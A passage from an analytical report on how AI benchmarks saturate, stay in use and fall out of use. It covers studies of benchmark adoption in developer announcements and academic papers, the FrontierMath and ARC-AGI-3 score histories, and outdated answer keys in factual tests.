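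Some of this neglect may only reflect gaps in Papers With Code's coverage. Ott and colleagues estimated that coverage by drawing 365 papers at random from those that cited 20 benchmark datasets and counting how many reported a new best result. They found 14, which implied about 291 in the whole collection. Papers With Code had 95, so they concluded that it covered about a third of record-setting results. An estimate based on 14 papers is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Some benchmarks that seem to have had no users must therefore have had a few. But an earlier analysis that Ott and colleagues cite found that the missing papers mostly had few citations, so probably not many of the seemingly neglected benchmarks were heavily used.

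Ott and colleagues sorted curves of the best scores over time by shape. They included only curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several performance measures. In 460 curves, the best score rose fairly steadily. In 378, it came close to its final level very early and then hardly moved. In the other 241, it stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

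Ott and colleagues scaled each curve to its own best result, not to a perfect score, so a benchmark stuck at 60% can have the same shape as one stuck at 99%. The second of these shapes, about 35% of the curves, is therefore not a count of saturated benchmarks, though it is sometimes taken as one. Ott and colleagues suggest that a curve may be flat because models have reached the ceiling, the technology has stopped improving on that task, or researchers have lost interest. Someone who looked at the benchmarks with the 241 late jumps during their flat years could easily have declared them finished.

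Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used benchmark datasets from 2018 with 20 that hardly anyone had used. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. The popular datasets also served more kinds of task, and half of them had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no detectable difference.

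This gives some support to the argument that a benchmark's early visibility affects its later use. But the sample is small and drawn from the two extremes, and authors at leading institutions may also make better datasets, as Ott and colleagues suggest. Leaderboards are similarly ambiguous evidence. A leaderboard makes a test easier to use and supplies the comparison scores that a new benchmark lacks, but a team that builds one probably also put more work into everything else.

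These figures and the study of 60 benchmarks suggest that saturation may not be the most common end for a benchmark. Several strong models have to be tested on a benchmark before anyone can tell that it no longer separates them, and for many benchmarks this never happens.

### From launch to near-perfect scores

Neither study measures how many months a particular benchmark lasted, but the dates are public for a few prominent tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is among the best documented. Epoch AI added this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems to FrontierMath as its hardest part, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives its date as 1 July 2025. Two problems are public, and scores normally refer to the other 48. The best model on the day of the announcement was o4-mini, which solved three problems (6.25%), according to Manifold's prediction market question *What will be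 the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%), as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reported, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and declared the benchmark saturated.

That is about 14 months from launch to near the ceiling, but the first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) for each problem, because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems and adjusted several models' scores. In May it warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. It released a corrected version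 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page says that 12 of the Tier 4 problems were repaired and seven removed, which left 43, two of them public. A model would score 98% by solving 40 of the other 41.

These repairs could account for much of the rise. If no model could have earned credit on the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may therefore have been much closer to the maximum than it seemed. Scores for the same models on both versions would be needed to tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the repairs.

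The errors may also have misled people about how long FrontierMath would last. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated, and called this guesswork, that repeated runs of all these models would never solve more than 70%. Epoch AI's June update later corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It isn't clear how many of these were among the unsolved ones, but errors in the test probably caused some of the apparent limit.

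As FrontierMath's funder, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems in Tier 4, so its models' scores may be affected by contamination. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Access doesn't seem to have helped on Tier 4, but with so few problems the difference may be due to chance, and the check doesn't cover later models.

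ARC-AGI-3 seems to have had an even shorter life, though this depends on how one runs it. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best frontier model at 0.50%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported that on 3 September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and had a near-perfect score with a custom adapter.

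GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that passes each turn of the game to the model and determines what the model can remember. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed.

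OpenAI had already complained about this with an earlier model. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model had these two features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark would be unfair, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer intended.

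ARC-AGI-3 was saturated after about six months in the Provider Adapter harness but is not yet saturated in the Standard harness. The questions are identical, so the harness alone determines whether the benchmark can show a difference in performance. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, where they barely distinguish Astra at full effort from Astra with its reasoning switched off.

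OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because people often need more actions than the human baseline allows. By the looser definition, which counts a test as saturated once models outperform people, ARC-AGI-3 might therefore be saturated even at 62.7%. (Astra's score comes from a different set of games, so this comparison is only approximate.)

ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, in March 2025 and its successor a year later. The time a benchmark takes to be replaced may differ from the time it takes to be saturated, because an organisation can release a new test before the old one is saturated or well after. ARC Prize says that its benchmarks have to advance along with the models, so replacement depends on planning as much as on scores.

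These lifetimes fit the Epoch AI staff member's estimate that very good benchmarks last a year or two and most others only months. They don't confirm it, because FrontierMath and ARC-AGI are famous tests whose makers tried to make them unusually hard. Their final scores also come from a single model, so those scores can't show whether the top models are tied.

### Why saturation data can't explain continued use

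A high share of young benchmarks are already saturated, which suggests that many tests have a short useful life. Some apparent loyalty to old tests may therefore result from how quickly tests become outdated. A company could adopt a new benchmark promptly and still be reporting an outdated one a year later.

Scores alone can't show whether companies do resist. Akhtar and colleagues checked whether benchmarks that appear more often in developers' technical reports are more saturated. After adjusting for the benchmarks' age, they found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.05. Two opposite effects could be cancelling out, so this result doesn't show that saturation and use are unrelated. Developers might tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make those benchmarks saturate sooner and the correlation positive. Developers might also drop benchmarks once they saturate,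 which would make the correlation negative.

The link between a benchmark's age and its saturation also has several possible explanations. An old benchmark has had more time to leak into training data, and developers have had more time to tune their models to it. Models have also improved in general since its release, which would have raised scores even if no developer had seen the questions. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation but say that their analysis doesn't identify the mechanism. A comparison with newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, like the one between GSM8k and GSM1k, could separate general progress from leakage and tuning, because only general progress should raise scores on questions that nobody has seen.

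Testing whether saturation makes developers drop a benchmark requires following the same benchmarks over time and recording when the leading models became indistinguishable on each one and when each developer stopped reporting its score. Akhtar and colleagues have scores from only one point in time. Ott and colleagues have many years of scores, but they count a benchmark as disbanded when new results stop appearing on Papers With Code, which can happen because researchers gave up on the test, because it was saturated, or because nobody entered the results. The date when a developer stopped reporting a score has to come from what developers publish when they release a model.

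## Counts of the benchmarks that developers report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks found in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Most are recent, and most appear in very few announcements. Old benchmarks still appear, but how prominent they are depends heavily on the developer.

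### Counting the announcements of 2025

Baack and colleagues chose the developers using model rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and a list of notable models in Stanford's AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The team read press releases and company blog posts, but not research papers or the technical documents called model cards or system cards. They counted different sizes of a model as one release, but a "Pro" and a "Flash" version as two. Of the 139 releases, 27 mentioned no benchmark.

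A plain count of mentions would favour whatever tests the busiest developers like. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases).

A benchmark that one developer reports in 25 releases scores √(1 × 25) = 5. One that five developers report in a total of 10 releases scores √(5 × 10), or about 7.1, and ranks higher.

### Mostly new, mostly rare

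Of the 231 benchmarks, 71.9% came out in the last three years, including 31.6% in 2024 and 28.1% in 2025. These percentages count each benchmark once, no matter how many announcements mention it, so they don't measure how often developers still report old ones. If a developer reported MMLU with every model and added one new test each time, almost all the benchmarks on its list would be new.

Most of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%), appear in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appear in only one release. This is partly because companies test their models on their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and about half of these were from 2025. Even if no other company used any of the 36, they would make up only about a quarter of the 146. The rest are outside tests that only one of the 11 developers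 used.

The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, which takes its questions from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination for school students. It appears in 46.8% of the release announcements analysed. The tenth most common benchmark appears in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The paper doesn't give the total number of announcements, but all three percentages fit a total of 94, which would mean that 44 included AIME 2025. The chance that two announcements picked at random both include AIME 2025 is about 22%.

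Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow very limited comparison between models. That may be somewhat too pessimistic, because an announcement can also give rivals' scores, and the dataset records only which benchmarks a developer mentioned. Developers also make comparison harder by describing the same test differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that mention LiveCodeBench, a programming test, describe it as a test of coding. Others describe it as a test of reasoning or, in one case, of "cost-efficient intelligence".

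The fragmentation also bears on the comparability argument. Developers evidently often try new tests that no other developer is using, alongside the ones they already report, but most new tests fail to attract a second developer.

New tests made up a much larger share in some areas than in others. The totals and the last column are calculated from the paper's published shares.

| Ability tested | Benchmarks | From 2025 | From 2023–24 | Older |
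|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 | 8 | 25 | 18 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 45 | 9 | 22 | 14 |
| Coding | 25 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Using tools | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Strategic planning | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Strategic planning here means working out and carrying out the intermediate steps towards a goal. All 12 planning benchmarks were new, compared with 8 of the 51 in mathematics. Old tests may be slowing the arrival of new ones in mathematics, but the table isn't enough to establish this, because there may have been no old planning tests to keep. Models had only recently become good enough at long tasks for anyone to advertise the ability.

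### Who still reports MMLU

The ranks for different kinds of model are the most useful part of the dataset for studying why outdated benchmarks stay in use. Closed models are available only through their developers' services. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and developers of fully open-source models also release material such as training data and code.

| Benchmark | Overall rank | Closed (35 models) | Open-weight (94) | Fully open-source (10) |
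|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 4 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 4 | 7 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 6 | 10 | – |
| MMLU | 10 | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH | 11 | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| MMMLU | 11 | 8 | 19 | – |

MMLU ranks tenth overall, but its rank varies widely by type of model. It is first for fully open-source models, sixth for open-weight models and 35th for closed ones. The first-place rank is based on only ten models, and more than half of the benchmarks in their announcements appear just once, so a few mentions are enough for a high rank. That rank may reflect the habits of one or two developers. The open-weight rank is based on far more releases.

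This roughly fits the narrower incentive argument, under which the leading companies should drop a saturated test early while others keep it. But open developers may also have a technical reason to keep old tests. Baack and colleagues included base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Open developers are more likely to release base models, and an old multiple-choice test may suit these models better than a long task with tools.

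MMMLU, in the last row of the table, is a translation of MMLU's questions into other languages. It ranks eighth among the benchmarks reported for closed models, so companies that had mostly stopped announcing MMLU scores were still announcing scores on the same questions in translation. The translated scores are useful because a model can answer a question correctly in English but not in another language. But someone who looked only for the name "MMLU" would wrongly conclude that these companies had abandoned its questions.

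GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of a benchmark that the leading developers kept reporting after it was saturated. It was their most popular benchmark in 2025, although it was not yet saturated for part of that year.

### How quickly new tests spread

Baack and colleagues also drew adoption curves for the benchmarks they dated to 2025, showing the cumulative number of announcements that mentioned each benchmark after its release. SWE-bench Verified was mentioned in by far the most announcements, followed by Humanity's Last Exam.

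SWE-bench Verified doesn't belong in this group, because OpenAI published it in August 2024. Its curve therefore starts months after its launch and can't be used to measure how fast developers adopted it. AIME 2025 has the opposite problem. It comes from a 2025 contest and has more mentions than any other benchmark, so it should lead that year's tests. The dataset dates each benchmark by the first version of its paper, which may explain both anomalies, since neither test began as a paper.

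Moving SWE-bench Verified to 2024 would change the shares for 2024 and 2025 by only 0.4 of a percentage point each and leave the three-year figure unchanged. It would affect the adoption curves more, because they would lose their fastest case. Humanity's Last Exam would then be the better example of fast adoption. Its preprint appeared in January 2025, and by the end of the year it ranked ninth overall and sixth among closed models, so the adoption lag for a prominent test can be well under a year. The curves can't show retirement, because a running total never falls.

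The counts also don't show much effect from criticism. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its criticism of the answer key in July 2025. Only about half of the test's first year was left by then, so mentions became more frequent after the criticism. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that a benchmark's faults have little influence on its popularity, though mentions might have risen faster without the criticism.

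### Counts that reach into 2026

For *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models, 91 from 2025 and 26 from the first four months of 2026. Several of the team work at Alibaba, whose models are among those covered. They started with 416 benchmarks and kept 158, mainly by excluding those with results from fewer than three models. The large number of exclusions is consistent with the announcements, where 51.9% of benchmarks appear in only one or two releases.

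Their index gives each benchmark a score for its "health":

H = 0.3263 D + 0.3574 A + 0.3163 I

D measures how well the benchmark separates models. It combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread of the middle 80% of scores. A measures the room left for improvement. It is mostly 1 minus the average score, with extra weight for stronger models and a small adjustment for how fast scores are rising. The third component, I, measures adoption. It is the square root of the share of models with reported scores on the benchmark, again weighted by capability. The weights on D, A and I come from a statistical procedure that gives more weight to components that vary a lot and overlap little with the others.

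Humanity's Last Exam ranks first in the index with a score of 0.68. MMLU ranks 126th with 0.25, and GSM8K ranks 140th with 0.22. But GPQA Diamond ranks 13th with 0.51, and about half of its score comes from adoption. Because the index treats wide use as a sign of health, it is badly suited to finding tests that are both popular and outdated. Its D component also measures discriminative power across all models, while the loss that matters here is among the strongest ones.

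Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks with a reputation for being saturated (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP, HellaSwag, C-Eval and ARC-Challenge) with five that are still active at the frontier, including Humanity's Last Exam. They report that the saturated group has become less common in recent frontier reports, while the active group still appears. The comparison is partly circular, because one criterion for the active group was that its tests remain in recent frontier reports. Neither group includes GPQA Diamond, which developers report for 74 of the 117 models, more than any other benchmark. Counting it as saturated would have made the contrast between the groups much less clear.

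The adoption component is better evidence. Squaring it gives the share of models that report a benchmark, weighted toward stronger models. This can be compared with the unweighted share.

| Benchmark | Models reporting it, of 117 | Plain share | Share weighted by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% |
| MMLU | 21 | 18% | 11% |
| MATH-500 | 14 | 12% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 40% | 33% |
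| MMMLU | 17 | 15% | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 63% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% |
| BrowseComp | 36 | 31% | 42% |

If developers reported a test equally often for weak and strong models, the two shares would be the same. The weighted share is clearly lower for GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-500, so these tests remain in use mainly in reports on weaker models. It is also lower for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, but by less. The weighted share is higher for Humanity's Last Exam and for BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, so these two are reported more often for stronger models.

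MMMLU, a translation of MMLU, again differs from the original in that developers report it more often for stronger models. It leaves about as little room for higher scores as MMLU does. The average score, weighted towards stronger models, is about 89% on MMMLU and 88% on MMLU.

Zhu and colleagues' measure of capability also rises with the number of benchmarks reported for a model, so some models may appear strong only because their developers reported more benchmarks. The pattern still agrees with the announcements of 2025, which Baack and colleagues split by type of access without estimating capability.

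Zhu and colleagues also found that among benchmarks less than six months old, older ones had results from more models, with a correlation of 0.62. Across all 158 benchmarks, the correlation was almost zero (0.02). This suggests that benchmarks that catch on gain most of their adoption within about six months. Part of the early rise is automatic, because developers who release a model in January can't report its results on a benchmark that comes out in March. The sample also leaves out benchmarks with results from fewer than three models, so the six-month estimate applies only to benchmarks that caught on.

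In an update to June 2026, the team added 16 models, and the list of candidate benchmarks grew by 70, or more than four for each new model. The number of benchmarks with results from at least three models rose from 158 to 185. Three of the ten highest-ranked benchmarks changed in two months.

A benchmark that is adopted faster isn't necessarily more useful, as AIME shows. New questions appear every year in a familiar format, so nobody has to build a new benchmark or explain it to readers. By April 2026, six models in Zhu and colleagues' sample had scores on AIME 2026, with a weighted average of about 94%, compared with 89% for the 61 models with scores on AIME 2025. New questions remove the risk that a model has seen the answers, but AIME 2026 was close to saturation almost as soon as developers began to report it.

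### Old tests in reports on Indian models

In August 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* compiled the best scores in public documents for Indian models and two groups of foreign models. The Indian models' strongest results were on four old tests. Sarvam AI's Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, and the smaller Sarvam-30B scored 92.1% on HumanEval and 92.7% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

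The search found no scores on any of these four tests for the frontier models GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, or for three less powerful models, Inkling, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron 3 Super. The move away from MMLU may therefore have spread well beyond the closed developers who led it in 2025. But seven models are a small sample, and the paper covers only public scores that its two authors could find.

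The survey also helps to show whether developers of weaker models report old tests to inform readers or only to look competitive, because it includes their poor results on harder tests. Sarvam AI published several:

| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best frontier score in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | None found |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |

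Sarvam AI's use of MMLU therefore looks at least partly informative. The survey found no results from Sarvam or other Indian developers on the harder programming tests where frontier models now compete, such as SWE-bench Pro. A missing score could mean that a model did poorly, was not tested, or was tested but the result was not published.

Other Indian developers publish much less. Krutrim-2 has scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a test of Indian languages and culture, but the survey found no GPQA Diamond score for it. Of the 12 organisations that the Indian government's AI programme supports, only Sarvam AI reports results across several areas. The apparent national preference for old tests is therefore based largely on one company's results, plus a few scores from others.

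### Do entrenched tests ever leave?

These counts show that frontier developers do drop old benchmarks, but late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported MMLU in 2024. In 2025 it ranked 35th among the benchmarks reported for closed models, and by August 2026 the survey of Indian models found no MMLU score for any of its four frontier models. GPQA Diamond may be at an earlier stage of the same process, because it no longer separates the leading models but the survey still lists a score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

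The evidence for this sequence comes from different samples, so it gives only a rough idea of the timing. Baack and colleagues cover a single year and can't tell when any developer stopped reporting MMLU. Zhu and colleagues cover 16 months but mostly combine the months. Tracking the same 11 developers' announcements from 2020 onwards would show when each one stopped reporting MMLU, and whether they stopped together, as the comparability argument predicts, or one by one.

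Developers have the least room in an announcement, and the strongest reason to be selective. A test dropped from announcements may still appear in the system card published the same day. For example, Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or security in any of the announcements, because developers usually put safety results in system cards, which are longer. The technical reports that Zhu and colleagues used are a partial check on selective reporting, but developers choose what goes into those too.

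None of the three studies includes data on which benchmarks companies run internally. Published scores are enough for a reader who wants to compare models, but internal use matters more for the arguments that old benchmarks persist out of habit and because they are easy to rerun. Engineers could still use a benchmark every day after it had disappeared from every announcement.

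## Studies of academic papers and conferences

A company can publish benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, but academic researchers usually wait months for peer review. By the time a typical academic evaluation of a language model appears, the model it tested may be more than a year behind the best models available. Review time probably explains part of this gap, but many researchers also test a weaker model when a stronger one is available. They also still cite old tests whose answers are partly out of date.

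### From submission to publication

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three largest machine learning conferences, each meet once a year, roughly half a year after their submission deadlines. Journals vary more, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) puts the typical time from submission to publication at about 180 days in the fields it audited. It also calculates from Epoch AI's data that the frontier rose by about 12.5 ECI points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, the frontier advances about 6 points (12.5 × 180/365) between a typical paper's submission and its publication. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart.

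Research also takes time before submission. In the study of outdated factual tests described earlier, Jiang and colleagues compared the tests' answers with the facts as of 19 July 2025. They submitted their paper on 7 October to the shared review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs conferences on language technology. Three reviewers reported in early November, and on 5 December the area chair, who oversees the reviews, recommended the paper for Findings, a series for sound papers not accepted to the main conference. This round of review took only two months, but the newest models in the study were already about a year old when the paper was submitted. However, the paper was a resubmission, so an earlier round of review may account for part of that year.

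Preprints spare readers much of the wait for publication. Jiang and colleagues' paper was public in October, before any of these reviewers had submitted a review, and developers were reporting scores on Humanity's Last Exam long before the journal version appeared. A slow conference calendar is therefore a poor explanation for slow adoption of a benchmark whose questions and preprint are already online. Publication delays matter more in fields such as medicine, where people are reluctant to rely on studies before peer review.

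*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, 36% of which exist only as preprints, without peer review. One of these is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, which has more than 2,600 citations. Peer review doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark, but it can change how a result looks. One reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper calculated what share of each whole test was outdated. The paper didn't include these figures, which were much smaller than the percentages it emphasised.

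### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit covers new studies of old models, not old benchmarks. It is still relevant because a new benchmark can look harder than it is if its first published results come from weak models.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods publicly before posting the results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis based on its results. They started with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". Almost all were dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model and gave a numerical result. They designed the study around medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but many of the papers fall into a leftover category. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers and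 extracted the details, and two people checked samples of its work.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the ECI score of the most capable model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap is 10.45 points, based on the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. By field, the median ranges from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. The ECI is a general measure whose 59 benchmarks include chess puzzles, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A gap of 10 points therefore needn't mean the same loss of performance on a legal or medical task.

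The weakest part of the calculation is the date of the test. Only 872 papers gave a usable one. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed time between test and publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
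| 365 days | 3.83 |

In papers that state when the models were tested, the median gap is only 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, because the researchers could look for dates only in papers whose full text they had, and those came more often from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. But if most authors take closer to a year than to six months to publish, the 10.45-point gap greatly exaggerates how outdated the models were when they were tested.

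The first row of the table is the most useful for someone reading a new paper, because it roughly measures the gap on the day of publication and so depends less on guesses about the test date. At 12.5 points a year, 14.84 points is about 14 months. It is much less clear how much of that time passed before the test and how much between the test and publication.

#### Why researchers test weaker models

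In the first version of the audit, from May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review and the rest to cost, access, the choice of weaker models and reporting habits. They dropped this split in the revised version and now say that a typical publication delay can't simply be subtracted from the gap. The original calculation was doubtful because, for most papers, they had already moved the test date back by 180 days to allow for review. The gap was what remained after that delay, so subtracting review time again would count it twice.

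The best evidence that researchers' choices matter comes from models of nearly the same age. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model even though a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available at the estimated time of the test. Slow publication can't explain this choice. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, which is exactly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That one pair probably accounts for much of the result, so the median is weak evidence about model families in general.

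Price is a plausible reason for such choices. The first version of the audit estimated that a frontier reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with a frontier limited to affordable models, which would have tested this explanation, but didn't because they lacked prices for each model on each date. Authors may also have chosen a weaker model because their readers were using it, which would make sense in a study of the free version of ChatGPT.

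#### A widening gap

The gap between the frontier and the models tested in papers grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The frontier rose by 12.5 points a year, which implies that the models in papers improved by only about 8 points a year. If the frontier rose steadily and researchers tested models after a constant delay, the gap would stay the same.

Part of the growth comes from the data starting in 2023, when 95% of papers had a gap of either zero or 12.63 points, presumably because researchers had few models to choose from. Later papers could fall much further behind. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, and the typical gap was about 29 points. But only 207 of these papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others give only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead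 used each paper's date to help guess the version, the overall median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

A separate study makes it less likely that guessed dates explain the trend. Gringras and Salahshoor report that Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found a growing lag when they examined 11,628 entries on language models from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of medical research. Bin Tareaf's team measured how old the newest model mentioned in each study was when the study was published, so they didn't need a test date or an ECI score. Their result covers only medicine and doesn't account for each model's capability, but it supports the claim that academic evaluations are falling further behind.

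The wording of abstracts makes the lag harder to notice. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the model tested. Authors also leave out settings that can change a score, such as whether an optional reasoning mode was on. Of the abstracts about models with such a mode, 2.2% state whether it was on. In the papers whose full text was available, the share was 21.2%.

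### What old models can still teach

An outdated result can still be correct. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any study with a newer model, so they stress that they measured "distance from the frontier, not distance from truth". They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. Newer models might still give different answers, but this finding doesn't support the suspicion that some papers are pessimistic because they test older models than other papers do.

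In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who studies text generation, distinguishes results that age quickly from results that last. He sees little value in knowing that one obsolete model beat another by a few points. The best score across a set of models is more useful, in his view, because it shows how close a task was to being solved. He is most interested in failures shared by every model tested, since these may point to a limitation of the technology.

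In one randomised trial, members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what might be wrong in a fictional medical case. They named at least one relevant condition in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A control group without a language model, who could use a search engine, did better, at 55% to 67%. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the case description directly. The models had enough medical knowledge, but they and their users failed to communicate the right information to each other.

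As Reiter points out, GPT-4o's lead over Command R+ in that trial isn't reliable evidence about their successors. The communication problem could well persist in newer models, because it depends partly on what patients think to mention. But three models from the same period may share a weakness that newer ones lack. A newer model might ask better questions, and only another trial with real people could show whether it does.

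If an old model solves nearly all of a new benchmark, current frontier models probably will too, so researchers can skip it. If a paper tests only old models and they fail, current models may find the benchmark either hard or easy, so developers can't tell from the paper whether it is worth running.

### Old factual tests

Jiang and colleagues examined five commonly used tests of whether models give factual answers: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They used a language model to pick out the questions in each test whose answers can change over time, then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. Finally, a language model judged whether the current answer, the benchmark's answer key and the tested model's answer agreed.

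The paper reports how often the answer key differed from the current fact, and how often a model lost a mark for being up to date. Both are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only. Across the five tests and eight models, models lost marks for current answers on between 7.6% and 24.1% of these questions. One anonymous reviewer objected that the paper didn't say what share of each whole test was affected, and calculated it by multiplying the published shares. The last column below uses the same calculation for the marks that GPT-4o-mini lost.

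| Test and year | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, outdated key | Whole test, outdated key | Whole test, marks GPT-4o-mini lost for current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

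In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues argued that figures for whole tests understate the problem because only time-sensitive questions can become outdated. The faults are serious for someone who wants to know whether a model's knowledge is current, because the time-sensitive questions are the ones that test this. But papers normally report a score on the whole test, and GPT-4o-mini's whole-test score fell by at most about 4.5 points, and by less than half a point on TriviaQA. Such a drop could reorder models with similar scores but wouldn't make a good model look bad.

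#### How reliable the percentages are

One reviewer and the area chair worried that the study relied on language models at nearly every step with limited human checking. The authors replied that people had checked samples from each stage, and that the judgements of whether two answers agreed were right 97% of the time. The search for current answers was less accurate, with annotators accepting 89.5% of the 105 answers they reviewed. If each wrong answer made a correct answer key look outdated, the true share of outdated keys in Natural Questions would be about 15%, not 24%.

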